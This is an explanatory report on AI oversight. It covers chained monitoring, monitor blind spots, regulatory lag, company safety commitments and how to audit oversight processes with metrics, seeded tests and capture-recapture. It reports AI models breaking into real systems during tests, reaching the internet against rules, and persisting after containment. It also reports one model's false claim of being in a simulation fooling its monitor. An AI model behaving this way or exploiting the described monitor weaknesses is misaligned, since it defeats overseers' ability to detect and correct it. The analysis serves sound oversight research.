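Splitting oversight into more steps can help. A trusted model checks one that is slightly stronger, which then checks a stronger one still, and so on. Each check is easier, but all of them have to succeed. Suppose the target is 500 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game gives an overseer a 200-point advantage over an equally capable opponent. With one step, the overseer is effectively 300 points behind and has a 15% chance of succeeding. With two equal steps, each overseer is 50 points behind and has a 43% chance, so the chance that both succeed is 18%. With three steps, the combined chance drops to 16%. If the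 game favours the opponent when both sides are equally capable, one step is best.

These figures aren't forecasts, because the games are simple, Engels and colleagues told the models to deceive, and all of the models date from 2025 or earlier. Most agents aren't trying to defeat their monitors, and a company can give a monitor more information than the overseers in these games had. The study is more useful for showing that how well supervision keeps up depends on the task. In the code game, greater general ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, while in debate it helped the judge and did almost nothing for the debaters. A company therefore can't assume that a better model will be able to monitor the next one well enough.

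Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems may also share blind spots. Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of failures. If their errors are independent, only 1% of failures get past both. But if the second monitor can't see half of the failures that the first one misses, 5.5% get through. In the Mythos 5 incident, for example, the model's false statement that it was in a simulation also misled the monitor that read its transcript.

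Someone therefore has to check what the screen lets through. If it misses 50 harmful actions among 10 million, a person sampling at random has to read about 200,000 actions to find one of them. Naito objects that a person who relies on an unverified AI checker is certifying work that nobody has reviewed.

Random sampling partly answers this objection, because the sample doesn't have to grow with the number of actions. Checking 10,000 actions gives almost the same precision whether the system took 10 million or 10 billion. A fixed number of staff can therefore keep measuring how often a screen fails in common ways, but they can't stop the failures outside their sample.

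### Fewer errors and reversible actions

AI systems might also make fewer mistakes as they improve. In the workload example, unreviewed actions increase 30-fold in three years. To keep total harm constant, the average harm from each unreviewed action would have to fall by 97% over those three years, or by about two-thirds each year.

In the first version of *The Supervision Paradox* (2026), Naito replies that the error rate of such a system can never reach zero, and cites a mathematical proof that language models can't avoid all false statements. He concludes that the total loss must grow without limit as volume increases. This doesn't follow, because if the error rate halves every time the volume doubles, the number of errors stays the same even though the rate never reaches zero. His stronger reply is that people check a system less carefully as it becomes more accurate, so the errors that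 remain are more likely to get through.

The Faros data suggest that errors don't always grow as fast as volume. Bug counts rose by 9% while merged pull requests rose by 98%, so recorded bugs per pull request fell by about 45%. But developers record only the bugs that someone finds, and hurried reviewers find fewer. GitHub's figures are also ambiguous. According to @IT, developers merged 83% of agent-started pull requests within two weeks in February 2026 and 90% by September, compared with about 86% of other pull requests. The agents may have written better code, or the reviewers may have become less strict.

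The work an AI system replaces also matters. Suppose people at the benefits office decide 10,000 claims a year and get 2% wrong, making 200 errors. An AI system that gets 1% wrong would make 100, even if nobody reviewed its decisions. If the lower cost of each decision then led the office to reassess everyone four times a year, there would be 400 errors. Naito points out that error rates from controlled tests may not hold in real use, and that the total number of serious failures is what counts. His point about totals applies to the extra reassessments, but it is a poor reason to reject a system that does the existing work better.

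Reviewers also don't need to catch every error in advance. If only 5% of an agent's actions are irreversible, reviewers who can cover 10% of all its actions can check every irreversible one and have half their time left. At the growth rates in the example, they would become unable to check all the irreversible actions in less than ten months. The organisation can prevent this by giving agents fewer tools with irreversible effects, so that those actions grow more slowly than the rest.

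Undoing an action also requires someone to notice that it was wrong. An interviewee in the study by Newman and colleagues described an AI-written fix for an email product that solved one problem but would have damaged how almost everyone viewed their mail. The team realised this only after accepting the change. Developers can restore an earlier version of a program, but they can't recall messages customers missed or sent in the meantime. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that rollbacks and emergency stops may not work at all for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

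### Whether use must contract

Naito argues that because the law fixes who is responsible and biology limits how much people can check, only the volume of AI output can change. He concludes that as AI becomes more capable, its autonomous use must contract in fields where errors cause severe harm and no mechanical test can show whether the output is right. In the first version of his paper, he expects institutions to exclude autonomous AI from the riskiest decisions, such as life-or-death medical judgements, and proposes daily caseload caps and a ban on batch approvals for other work.

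Even if his premises are right, they support a limit on AI use better than a lasting decline in it. An organisation that reviews 10% of its AI's actions and wants to review all of them has to cut its use by 90%. If its review staff then grows by 25% a year, its AI use can grow at the same rate. Use keeps shrinking only if the time per review grows faster than the staff. If that time doubles every year, the same staff growth still leaves reviewers able to handle 37.5% fewer actions each year.

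Naito has since narrowed his claim. *Flow-by-Flow* limits it to open systems, where anyone can submit work, as in patent applications, court filings and scientific publishing. The paper accepts that supervision may keep pace when a hospital's own staff use AI for diagnosis, because the hospital controls the number of cases. Open systems seem to be under pressure. Japan's patent office received 82,188 applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November, and the trade press linked the surge to AI-assisted drafting.

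His newer proposal is to estimate the burden of each submission from features that software can count, such as its length and number of references, and to cap reviewers' hours. People who submit far more than usual would have to wait in person, or give up their own time in some other way, for each extra item. In his simulations, which use assumed growth rates, this delayed overload by a median of three years compared with strengthening supervision alone. In most of them, the advantage disappeared if the effect wore off within about six years. A cap protects the quality of review, but if submissions keep growing, either applicants face an ever-longer queue or the institution has to turn away a rising share of submissions.

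Other critics would change how AI is supervised instead of limiting its use. Kazim would have AI do the routine monitoring. Mitchell and colleagues want developers and employers to design agents and jobs around what supervisors need. Catalini and colleagues call for investment in verification, including better tools and training, and for companies to pay for the damage their unverified systems cause. In the earlier example, a company that had to pay the full £10 average damage per task would no longer gain by skipping the £5 check, and it wouldn't automate the task until checking became cheaper.

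The right approach depends on the work. When an agent writes code that software can test and developers can roll back, automated checks and random samples may be enough, and a cap would waste much of the agent's value. The case for a cap is much stronger when errors are severe and irreversible and only an expert can recognise them. Benefit claims fall in between. The office can correct a wrong refusal and pay what it owes, but by then the claimant may have lost their home.

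A limit can also be temporary, like Anthropic's freeze, and last only until the reviewers or their tools catch up. But a company that slows down alone may lose business to competitors that don't, and rules that would bind all of them take time to write.

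## The delay between new capabilities and the rules for them

The company safety policies, technical standards and laws that form the written part of a control programme usually arrive late. AI systems keep changing while people write a rule that would bind every developer. The delay runs from the appearance of a capability to the date a matching safeguard is in force, and it has four stages: someone notices the capability and its danger, the people with power agree that it needs a safeguard, they write one, and someone starts enforcing it.

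A rule can also fall out of date after it takes effect. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, describes a company that approves a model to summarise documents and later uses it to rank or screen them. The approval remains valid on paper, although nobody has reviewed the new use. A routine update from the model's provider can have the same effect. Erpenbach recommends that company boards reopen the approval after such changes.

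### Measuring the gap

The date a capability first appeared is the hardest to establish, because a model may have the capability for months before anyone notices it. The first documented instance gives the latest possible date, so the actual delay may be longer than the one measured from it.

For Anthropic, the delay started with the January 2026 break-in by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In April the company began a wide effort to harden its defences. It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights. But Anthropic admits that this work missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies. It did not discover until 24 July that its models had broken into real systems. By 31 August it had put a live classifier on its internal cybersecurity tests, moved the riskiest ones to stronger isolation,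 and asked outside testers to verify before every evaluation that the test is sealed. The delay therefore lasted seven to eight months, and more than 80% of it passed before Anthropic discovered the break-ins.

OpenAI's gap lasted about three months. A team noticed forbidden internet access around 26 May, but staff took weeks to agree that it was serious, and the company had strengthened its monitoring by 26 August. Neither company had to invent much, because Anthropic already ran live classifiers on its public models and OpenAI already had monitors that it did not run on these tests.

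The federal government saw the need for guidance before any of these incidents. In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that NIST add AI to its established methods for responding to incidents, according to ExecutiveGov. NIST held its workshop in May 2026, and the agencies published their ten practices that October, 15 months after the plan. Adapting existing cybersecurity guidance probably saved them time. The practices are voluntary, so the enforcement stage has not begun. NIST has also promised to revise its main incident guide, but the agency's plan sets no deadlines, according to MeriTalk.

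Legislation can take years to catch up with new capabilities. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Developers' duties under those rules began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. In November 2025 the Commission also proposed postponing the main rules for high-risk systems from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

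The US Congress has not yet agreed on a law to oversee AI. *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, by Wiblin, explains that a bill normally needs 60 of 100 votes in the Senate, and that overriding a presidential veto takes 67 there and 290 in the House of Representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 votes are probably within reach but that a veto would be hard to override. States have moved faster, though New York's reporting duties start only in January 2027. Semafor's *CEO of Anthropic warns against AI deregulation* reports that President Trump's 2025 budget bill included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. The ban, which would have stopped the legislators who were acting soonest, did not become law.

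Developers release models much more often than legislators pass laws. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Google released four Gemini 4 models in the autumn of 2026, the last on 18 November. Because those models belong to one generation, the last column of the table is based on a slower pace of one major release every three months.

| Safeguard | Clock starts | Clock stops | Gap | Major releases in that time |
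|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's monitoring of internal tests | Late May 2026 | 26 August 2026 | 3 months | 1 |
| Anthropic's safeguards for tests | January 2026 | 31 August 2026 | 7 to 8 months | 2 |
| Federal practices for such tests | January 2026 | 16 October 2026, voluntary only | About 9 months | 3 |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | November 2022, with ChatGPT | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for enforcement | 32 or 44 months | 10 or 14 |

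Four cases are too few to establish an average, and the EU rules cover far more than one company's tests do. But the order is unsurprising, since fewer people have to agree at a company than in a parliament.

Companies can also rewrite their policies quickly. Anthropic put four versions of its safety policy into effect between 24 February and 26 May 2026. Gathering the evidence for a change can take longer. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out how much its models could help someone make a biological weapon. In the post announcing the February version, Anthropic (2026) wrote that more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish.

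### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the underlying problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but know too little about its effects to regulate it well. By the time they know enough, companies and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive.

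Anthropic faced the first half of the dilemma when it wrote its original safety policy in September 2023, a time when language models were mostly chat programs. It specified safeguards in detail for the next level of capability but left the later levels largely undefined because it couldn't tell what they would require. The EU's legislators had the same problem with a draft that predated ChatGPT. Those who wait until they know more face the second half, because by then a new rule may force a business to rebuild products that its customers use every day.

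The dilemma explains why laws are slow better than it explains the incidents of summer 2026, which happened because developers did not apply a known safeguard. They already knew that an agent in a hacking test might try to reach the internet, which is why they tried to isolate the tests. Extending existing monitors to cover these tests would have taken fairly little effort.

Collingridge advised preferring decisions that are easy to correct later. A legislature can do this by giving a law a review date, and a developer can do it by keeping a new model on its own servers for a while before publishing the weights, since it can't take them back.

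### Why a company may loosen its commitments

A company can shorten the delay by promising in advance what it will do when a capability appears. The promise costs little while the capability is distant, but once the capability arrives, keeping the promise can cost more than breaking it. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its models reach a dangerous level. It estimates a 10% chance of this happening and expects a pause to cost $1 billion, so the expected cost of the promise is $100 million. If the promise earns $200 million worth of trust from customers and staff, the developer gains by making it. Once a model reaches the dangerous level, the pause costs the full $1 billion. If breaking the promise would lose the developer $400 million worth of trust, it saves $600 million by breaking it.

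In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to introduce stricter safeguards if a model passed a set capability level, and to pause development and release if it could not do so in time. On 24 February 2026, it dropped the commitment to pause. It kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, along with a list of nonbinding safety goals.

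Anthropic gave several reasons. The capability levels had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that it was high either. Governments had acted slowly. Some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve, and Anthropic cited research by the think tank RAND that judged the highest level of protection for model weights "currently not possible". The company also argued that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead. One executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

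Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They thought a pause would have been a credible warning to governments, and doubted that a report admitting to high risk would get the same reaction. They also worried that other companies would copy the weaker promise but not the new reports, and that Anthropic would largely be judging its own work. They added that if the problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should have pushed harder for regulation.

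Williams and Freund were less troubled than some critics because the old promise had been weaker than it looked. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same level without equivalent ones. Keeping the promise and relying on the footnote would have given the company a reason to understate the risk its own models added. They concluded that it is better to be honest about constraints than to retain commitments that a company won't follow. This is a fair defence of the new wording but a weaker one of the old, since many people had taken the promise as binding and Anthropic did not correct them.

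Nine months later, Anthropic did slow down alone, postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and pausing the general release of new frontier models, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. The company said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that it had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. This is some evidence against the fear that Anthropic would never pause without a binding promise. It is also in tension with the company's argument in February about the downsides of slowing down alone. But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and can end it when it likes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes such measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar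 la IA de frontera*.

### Slowing capability

One way to narrow the gap is to give rule-makers more time. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, AI company employees published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people, including senior executives, had signed it by the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not ask for an immediate slowdown.

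Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compared AI companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slowed down. An agreement can solve this only if each company can check that the others are keeping it. A September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026) therefore asked developers to negotiate a pacing framework that third parties could verify. Amodei acknowledges that some kinds of coordination are also legally difficult without government support. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi argues for starting early because companies and governments that wait until they need to slow down will either fail to coordinate or have to use much worse methods.

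Others want AI development to slow down now. Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should limit the growth of capabilities so that work on preventing risks can keep up. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. Christiano (2026), who formerly led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, takes a similar view in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*. He thinks developers should probably slow down until they have the security and governance to slow down more sharply later.

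*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlines legislation that would require a company that has trained a much more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The aim is to keep AI systems from speeding up their own development before people have studied the latest model. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version.

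The proposed wait may be too short to achieve what Amodei wants. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because researchers keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, companies would have to wait about 174 days to delay superintelligence by a year. The true figure is probably higher, because the 60-day wait added less delay per day of waiting (2.1 days) than the 14-day wait (2.6).

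These results depend on one model of a future that nobody can test, but they give a sense of scale. A delay of 126 days is more than three times the 38 days Anthropic took to extend its safeguards after noticing the July incidents. It is shorter than the time between NIST's May workshop and its October practices, and far shorter than any major law has taken. Such a delay would therefore help companies more than legislators.

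Competition with China is another difficulty. Amodei rejects a full pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He estimates that leading American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If only the Americans waited, a delay of about four months would shrink that lead to between two and eight months. Some politicians think the plan does too little. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026).

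### Making rules faster

Legislators can also shorten the delay by acting before a new capability appears. They can pass one law that sets the purpose and lets an agency write and update the details. They can also write a rule with an automatic trigger, so that it takes effect when a model meets a stated condition. Amodei's outline combines the two approaches. An agency would set capability thresholds, and a company could not train or release a model above a threshold without matching improvements in safety.

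In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to get from proposal to law. If every new capability needed its own act, the rules would always describe models that developers had already replaced. An agency with the right powers could change a threshold in weeks, because legislators would have to agree only once, when they gave it those powers.

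Both methods rely on measurements that hardly exist yet. Anthropic wrote its own thresholds, had full access to its own models and still couldn't tell whether the models had crossed them. An outside agency would find this harder, and a company facing an expensive rule would have good reason to dispute the result. Amodei's essay suggests no specific thresholds. OpenAI has also proposed a federal framework, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the proposal specified the limits on state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods, the thresholds or the assessing bodies. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, doubts that anyone could write risk-report requirements that a determined company couldn't game.

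A trigger can work with poor measurements if uncertain results are treated as crossing the threshold. Anthropic voluntarily introduced the stricter safeguards when its results were ambiguous. A law could likewise apply a rule whenever a company can't show that its model is below the threshold. This would impose safeguards on some models that don't need them, which is tolerable if the safeguard is a classifier but much less so if it is a ban on training.

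Delegation also gives officials considerable power. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complained that Amodei wrote pages about keeping AI under control without addressing how to control the regulators who could shut it down. He also argued that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competition. Courts and legislators can review an agency's decisions, but every review restores some of the delay that delegation removes.

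### Building resilience

If rules are going to be late, people can prepare for the harm that happens in the meantime. Resilience is a society's ability to withstand damage and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and want it to become central. They expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't think that aligning models and restricting access to them will be enough. They also argue that how fast AI transforms society will depend more on how quickly people and organisations change than on progress in capabilities. That gives institutions time to adapt, provided they reform.

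Resilience doesn't depend on the developer, so it can protect people from an open-weight model, a careless company or a foreign one that ignores the rules. For example, removing Claude Mythos 5's malicious package from a public registry didn't require knowing that an AI system had made it. But some real systems had already installed the package, so the removal limited the harm without preventing it. Resilience is also little help against irreversible damage, such as the publication of stolen patient records.

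Work on resilience to AI may no longer be neglected, at least financially. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience, according to Woollaston (2026) in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*. But committing money does not guarantee working defences. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that US operators of critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than they can protect themselves against its risks.

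That warning points to a weakness in the case for resilience. Hospitals, power companies and public agencies have to build these defences, and Kapoor and colleagues expect them to change slowly. Slow adoption limits the harm an AI system can do through the organisations that use it, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face came from an unreleased model that no customer had adopted. How much time institutions have also depends on whether AI speeds up its own development. Kapoor and colleagues found that agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers rejected the papers that the agents wrote. But METR found in November 2026 that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, The Straits Times reported. Both findings can be true, because the first is about agents working alone and METR's is about people working with them. The speed-up METR found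 is enough to widen the gap between new capabilities and the rules for them.

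## How to evaluate an oversight process

Even a rule introduced in time can fail, so someone has to check it. An outsider can ask three questions about any procedure in a control programme, and the answers often differ: does it exist, do people and systems follow it, and does it catch and correct failures?

At the kitchen shop, the agent didn't follow the written rule about returned goods. Everyone followed the rule that staff must approve refunds above £150, but it caught none of the wrong refunds because they were all smaller. An auditor who read the shop's policies on the eighth day would have found two sensible rules and no sign of trouble.

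Documents are good evidence only that a procedure exists. To find out whether anyone follows it, an auditor needs records made during the work, such as approvals, alerts and shutdowns, and has to compare them with what happened. To find out whether it works, the auditor also has to look for failures that the process missed, which the company's documents can't list because the company doesn't know about them.

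Part of a safeguard can stop working without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic disclosed an 11-month gap in its classifiers and revised its view of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as a result. Someone who read only a description of the safeguards during those months would have had no reason to suspect the gap. Similarly, METR and Redwood Research found weaknesses in OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents when they tested it.

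Gaube and colleagues judge human oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. At a minimum, a supervisor can take over when the system reaches its limits. Catching errors while the system appears to be working is harder, and getting the supervisor and the system to do better together than either would alone is harder still. To achieve this at the benefits office, the clerk would have to reverse the system's mistakes without reversing many of its correct decisions.

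Serious harm may be so rare that a careless company goes years without causing any, so an evaluator has to measure the oversight process as well as its outcomes.

### A maturity model

Manheim and Homewood propose a five-level scale for rating how well a team supervises an AI system. They adapted it from a scale that Microsoft researchers developed for responsible AI.

| Level | What the team does |
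|---|---|
| 1 | Uses controls without defining the risks or measuring whether the controls address them, and publishes nothing about the process |
| 2 | Publicises some safeguards, but has a patchy view of the risks and leaves key ones unaddressed |
| 3 | Correctly and publicly matches risks to safeguards, but has no full process for monitoring all the important ones |
| 4 | Publishes suitable safeguards along with the model, but covers only some stages of its life, or lacks continuous monitoring and reviews planned in advance |
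| 5 | Covers all appropriate risks, including those that others have disclosed in similar systems, publishes its safeguards before even internal use, and watches for new risks and uses |

Manheim and Homewood call level 1 controls "safety-washing" because these controls reassure people without protecting them. A company that documents safeguards for its public models but leaves internal tests largely unmonitored can reach level 4 at best. Both Anthropic and OpenAI had gaps of this kind in the first half of 2026.

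They also propose a short form for documenting each safeguard. It covers what the safeguard is, when it operates, which risks it addresses, what people do, what conditions it depends on, how it can fail and when someone will review it. If the kitchen shop had filled in this form for its £150 threshold, it would have had to write down how the threshold could fail. One obvious way is that the agent could make many small mistakes. The shop might then have added a check on small refunds before launch.

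The scale is useful for finding missing parts of a process, but a high level doesn't prove that the process works. Most of the criteria concern which risks a team has considered and what it has published. A team could meet all of them and still have reviewers who miss half of the failures in what they review. Manheim and Homewood accept that supervision can't be good enough for some risks, and they want developers to argue, in documents that outsiders can review, that their own supervision is good enough. Developers need numbers to support that argument.

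### Measuring the process

Manheim and Homewood suggest multiplying the rates of coverage, detection and remediation if nothing better is available. Suppose a company observes 90% of its AI systems' activity, detects 80% of the failures in that activity and properly corrects 70% of those it detects. It then corrects 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 50%, of all failures.

This assumes that failures are spread evenly. If half of them occur in the 10% of activity that nobody observes, the company corrects only 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7, or 28%, of all failures. A single score also may not show which step is weak, so an evaluator should ask for each measure separately. Each measure can still overstate how well the process works.

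| Measure | Definition | How a company could flatter it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of activity that the process observes, with riskier activity counting for more | Count routine chats and leave out tests, training or old systems |
| Detection rate | Share of seeded failures that the process catches | Plant obvious failures, or warn the staff |
| False-alarm load | Wrong flags that each reviewer has to handle per day | Raise the alarm threshold, or close flags without reading them |
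| Time to detect | From the event until the company notices it | Start the clock at the first alert |
| Time to decide | From noticing until someone with authority chooses a response | Count "keep watching" as a response |
| Time to contain | From the decision until the behaviour has stopped everywhere | Stop the clock when the first copy shuts down |
| Time to notify | From noticing until the people affected have a usable warning | Count a vague public statement |
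| Recurrence | Share of repaired faults that return within a set period | File the repeat as a new fault, or choose a short period |

OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face shows how much the definitions matter. Responders decided quickly on 27 June to let the test run continue, so OpenAI would have scored well on time to decide despite making the wrong decision. In July it blocked the test one day after it began to stop the runs, but nine days later it found another version of the model still running. It could have reported a containment time of either one day or ten. Recurrence also depends on what is counted. After OpenAI rebuilt its package service, agents reached the internet through it again within about two days, but a count of only the particular weaknesses OpenAI had blocked might have shown no recurrence.

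Averages can mislead too. If a company detects nine failures after one day each and a tenth after 200 days, its median detection delay is one day and its mean is about 21 days. An evaluator couldn't tell from either figure that one failure went undetected for 200 days. Evaluators should ask for the longest delays as well as the typical ones, and ask how far back the company searched.

Some measures are informative only in pairs. A company can eliminate false alarms by switching off its monitor, so the false-alarm load means little without the detection rate. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* summarises similar advice from Anthropic about testing its models. A model that refuses every question about suicide could score well on a test that counts refusals while failing a person in crisis, so Anthropic recommends measuring how often a model rejects harmless requests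 as well as how often it complies with harmful ones.

### Seeded tests

An evaluator can't calculate a detection rate from ordinary records, because nobody knows how many failures they contain. A seeded test solves this by planting a known number of failures. For example, the kitchen shop's accountant could create a fake customer once a week who returns one item and receives a refund for three. If the daily monitor flags the refund, the accountant can also see whether the bookkeeper passes the flag on and whether the manager acts. The accountant needs a private list of the fakes to cancel the payments afterwards.

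An oversight process can catch every failure planted in a test and still miss many real ones. Suppose an evaluator plants 60 failures and the process catches them all. A process with a true miss rate of 5% would do this with probability 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. The test therefore rules out miss rates above about 5% at the 95% confidence level, but not lower ones. If there are 1,000 real failures a year, the process could be missing about 50 of them.

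Statisticians use a shortcut called the rule of three: after a run of tests without a miss, the true miss rate could be as high as 3 divided by the number of tests. With 60 tests, this limit is 3 ÷ 60, or 5%. Lowering it to 1% takes 300 tests without a miss, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 3,000. One miss among the 60 would raise the limit to about 8%.

The rule assumes that the tests are independent and that the planted failures resemble the real ones. Suppose the 60 tests consist of six kinds of failure with ten near-identical copies of each, and the monitor catches either all the copies of a kind or none. The evaluator has then effectively run only six tests, and the miss rate could be as high as 39%. If real failures are subtler than the planted ones, the result doesn't apply to them.

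The people who write the tests should not be the people who built the monitor, and they should draw on failures at other companies as well as the company's own. Some tests need to take place over several steps. In its advice on model tests, Anthropic warns that people often extract harmful information by escalating gradually, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. A monitor that checks one action at a time could have the same weakness. Anthropic also recommends checking AI graders against human experts and recording each test's settings so that others can repeat it.

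### Estimating what nobody found

An evaluator can also estimate how many real failures remain hidden, by having two teams search the same records independently. Suppose one review finds 20 failures, the other finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team found 10 of the first team's 20, which suggests that it finds about half of all failures. If its 15 are half of the total, the total is 30:

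20 × 15 ÷ 10 = 30

Together the teams found 25 different failures (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain unseen. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake the same way, by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next.

The estimate is rough when the numbers are this small. With eight shared failures instead of ten, the estimated total would be 37.5, and the estimated number of unseen failures would rise from five to about ten.

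Shared blind spots cause a bigger problem. Suppose there are another 20 failures in a set of records that neither team opened. The teams' lists would not change and the estimate would still be 30, but the true total would be 50, with 25 unseen. If both teams tend to find the same easy failures, their lists overlap too much and the estimate comes out too low. Teams that divide the work have the opposite problem, because a small overlap makes the estimate too high.

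Capture-recapture estimates are unreliable when the two searches aren't independent, as with Anthropic's searches for break-ins. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a July review led to the discovery of three incidents, and that a later, wider search found those three and a fourth. The formula gives an estimated total of 3 × 4 ÷ 3 = 4, which would mean none were missed. But staff already knew about all four incidents before the wider search, so the estimate adds almost no evidence of that.

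The best second team differs from the first in its methods, its tools and what it expects to find. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes Claude's review of the company's assessment of misalignment. Claude may well notice errors that people overlook, but it is one of the models whose risks the report assesses, so its review can't replace an outside one.

### Why results expire

These results describe a particular process supervising particular models. When a stronger model arrives, the evaluator has to repeat at least some of the tests, even if the company hasn't changed any monitors or rules.

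Suppose a monitor misses 1% of an old model's failures. Half of a new model's failures are of the same kinds, and the monitor still misses 1% of those, but the other half are of a new kind, and it misses 40% of those. Its overall miss rate on the new model is 0.5 × 1% + 0.5 × 40%, or 20.5%. An evaluator who reused tests seeded only with the old kinds of failure would still measure a miss rate of 1%.

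A new model may also be better at recognising tests, which would make its behaviour during them less informative. Anthropic's August report lists this among its limitations, along with the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly as models get larger. Tests can also become too easy. According to the security commentary, Anthropic's best tests of whether models could automate research had saturated, meaning models scored too high for the tests to measure further progress.

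A report on fast-changing models starts to go out of date before it is published. The blogger Zvi noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's August risk report covered the period only up to 15 July, a month before publication. METR's review of its misalignment section came out on 20 October, 97 days after the cutoff.

Changes in use can have the same effect. Manheim and Homewood describe a self-driving car whose safety depends on a passenger who can take the wheel when rain blocks its sensors. If the owner starts sending children to school alone in the car, the safety argument no longer applies. Their documentation form has a line for such conditions, which a company could use as a list of reasons to test again.

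### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

In its August report, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. It had rated the same risk as very low in February. Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the level of risk, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, rather than because the safeguards or alignment training persuaded them. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one.

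The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, without the access to company information that Anthropic gave another METR team that month. They could judge whether the evidence in the report supported its conclusion, but they couldn't search Anthropic's systems for evidence the report had left out. Still, the internal version contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one, and these led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than a careful reader of the public version would have concluded.

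Their agreement won't last long. If the risk is low because the models can't yet do enough damage, each more capable model weakens the argument. Good safeguards might have carried over to the next model, although someone would still have had to test them.

In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on a different risk when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the conclusion, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

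More access led to a more specific disagreement. Anthropic shared a private version of the August report and extensive internal data with METR for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning. This matters for oversight because a company is supposed to notice an early warning before the danger arrives.

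In all three reviews, METR accepted Anthropic's rating of the current risk but questioned the evidence or the warning system behind it. Reporting only that an independent evaluator agreed with Anthropic would be accurate, but it would leave out most of what an outsider needs to know about the process.

### Evaluators inside the companies

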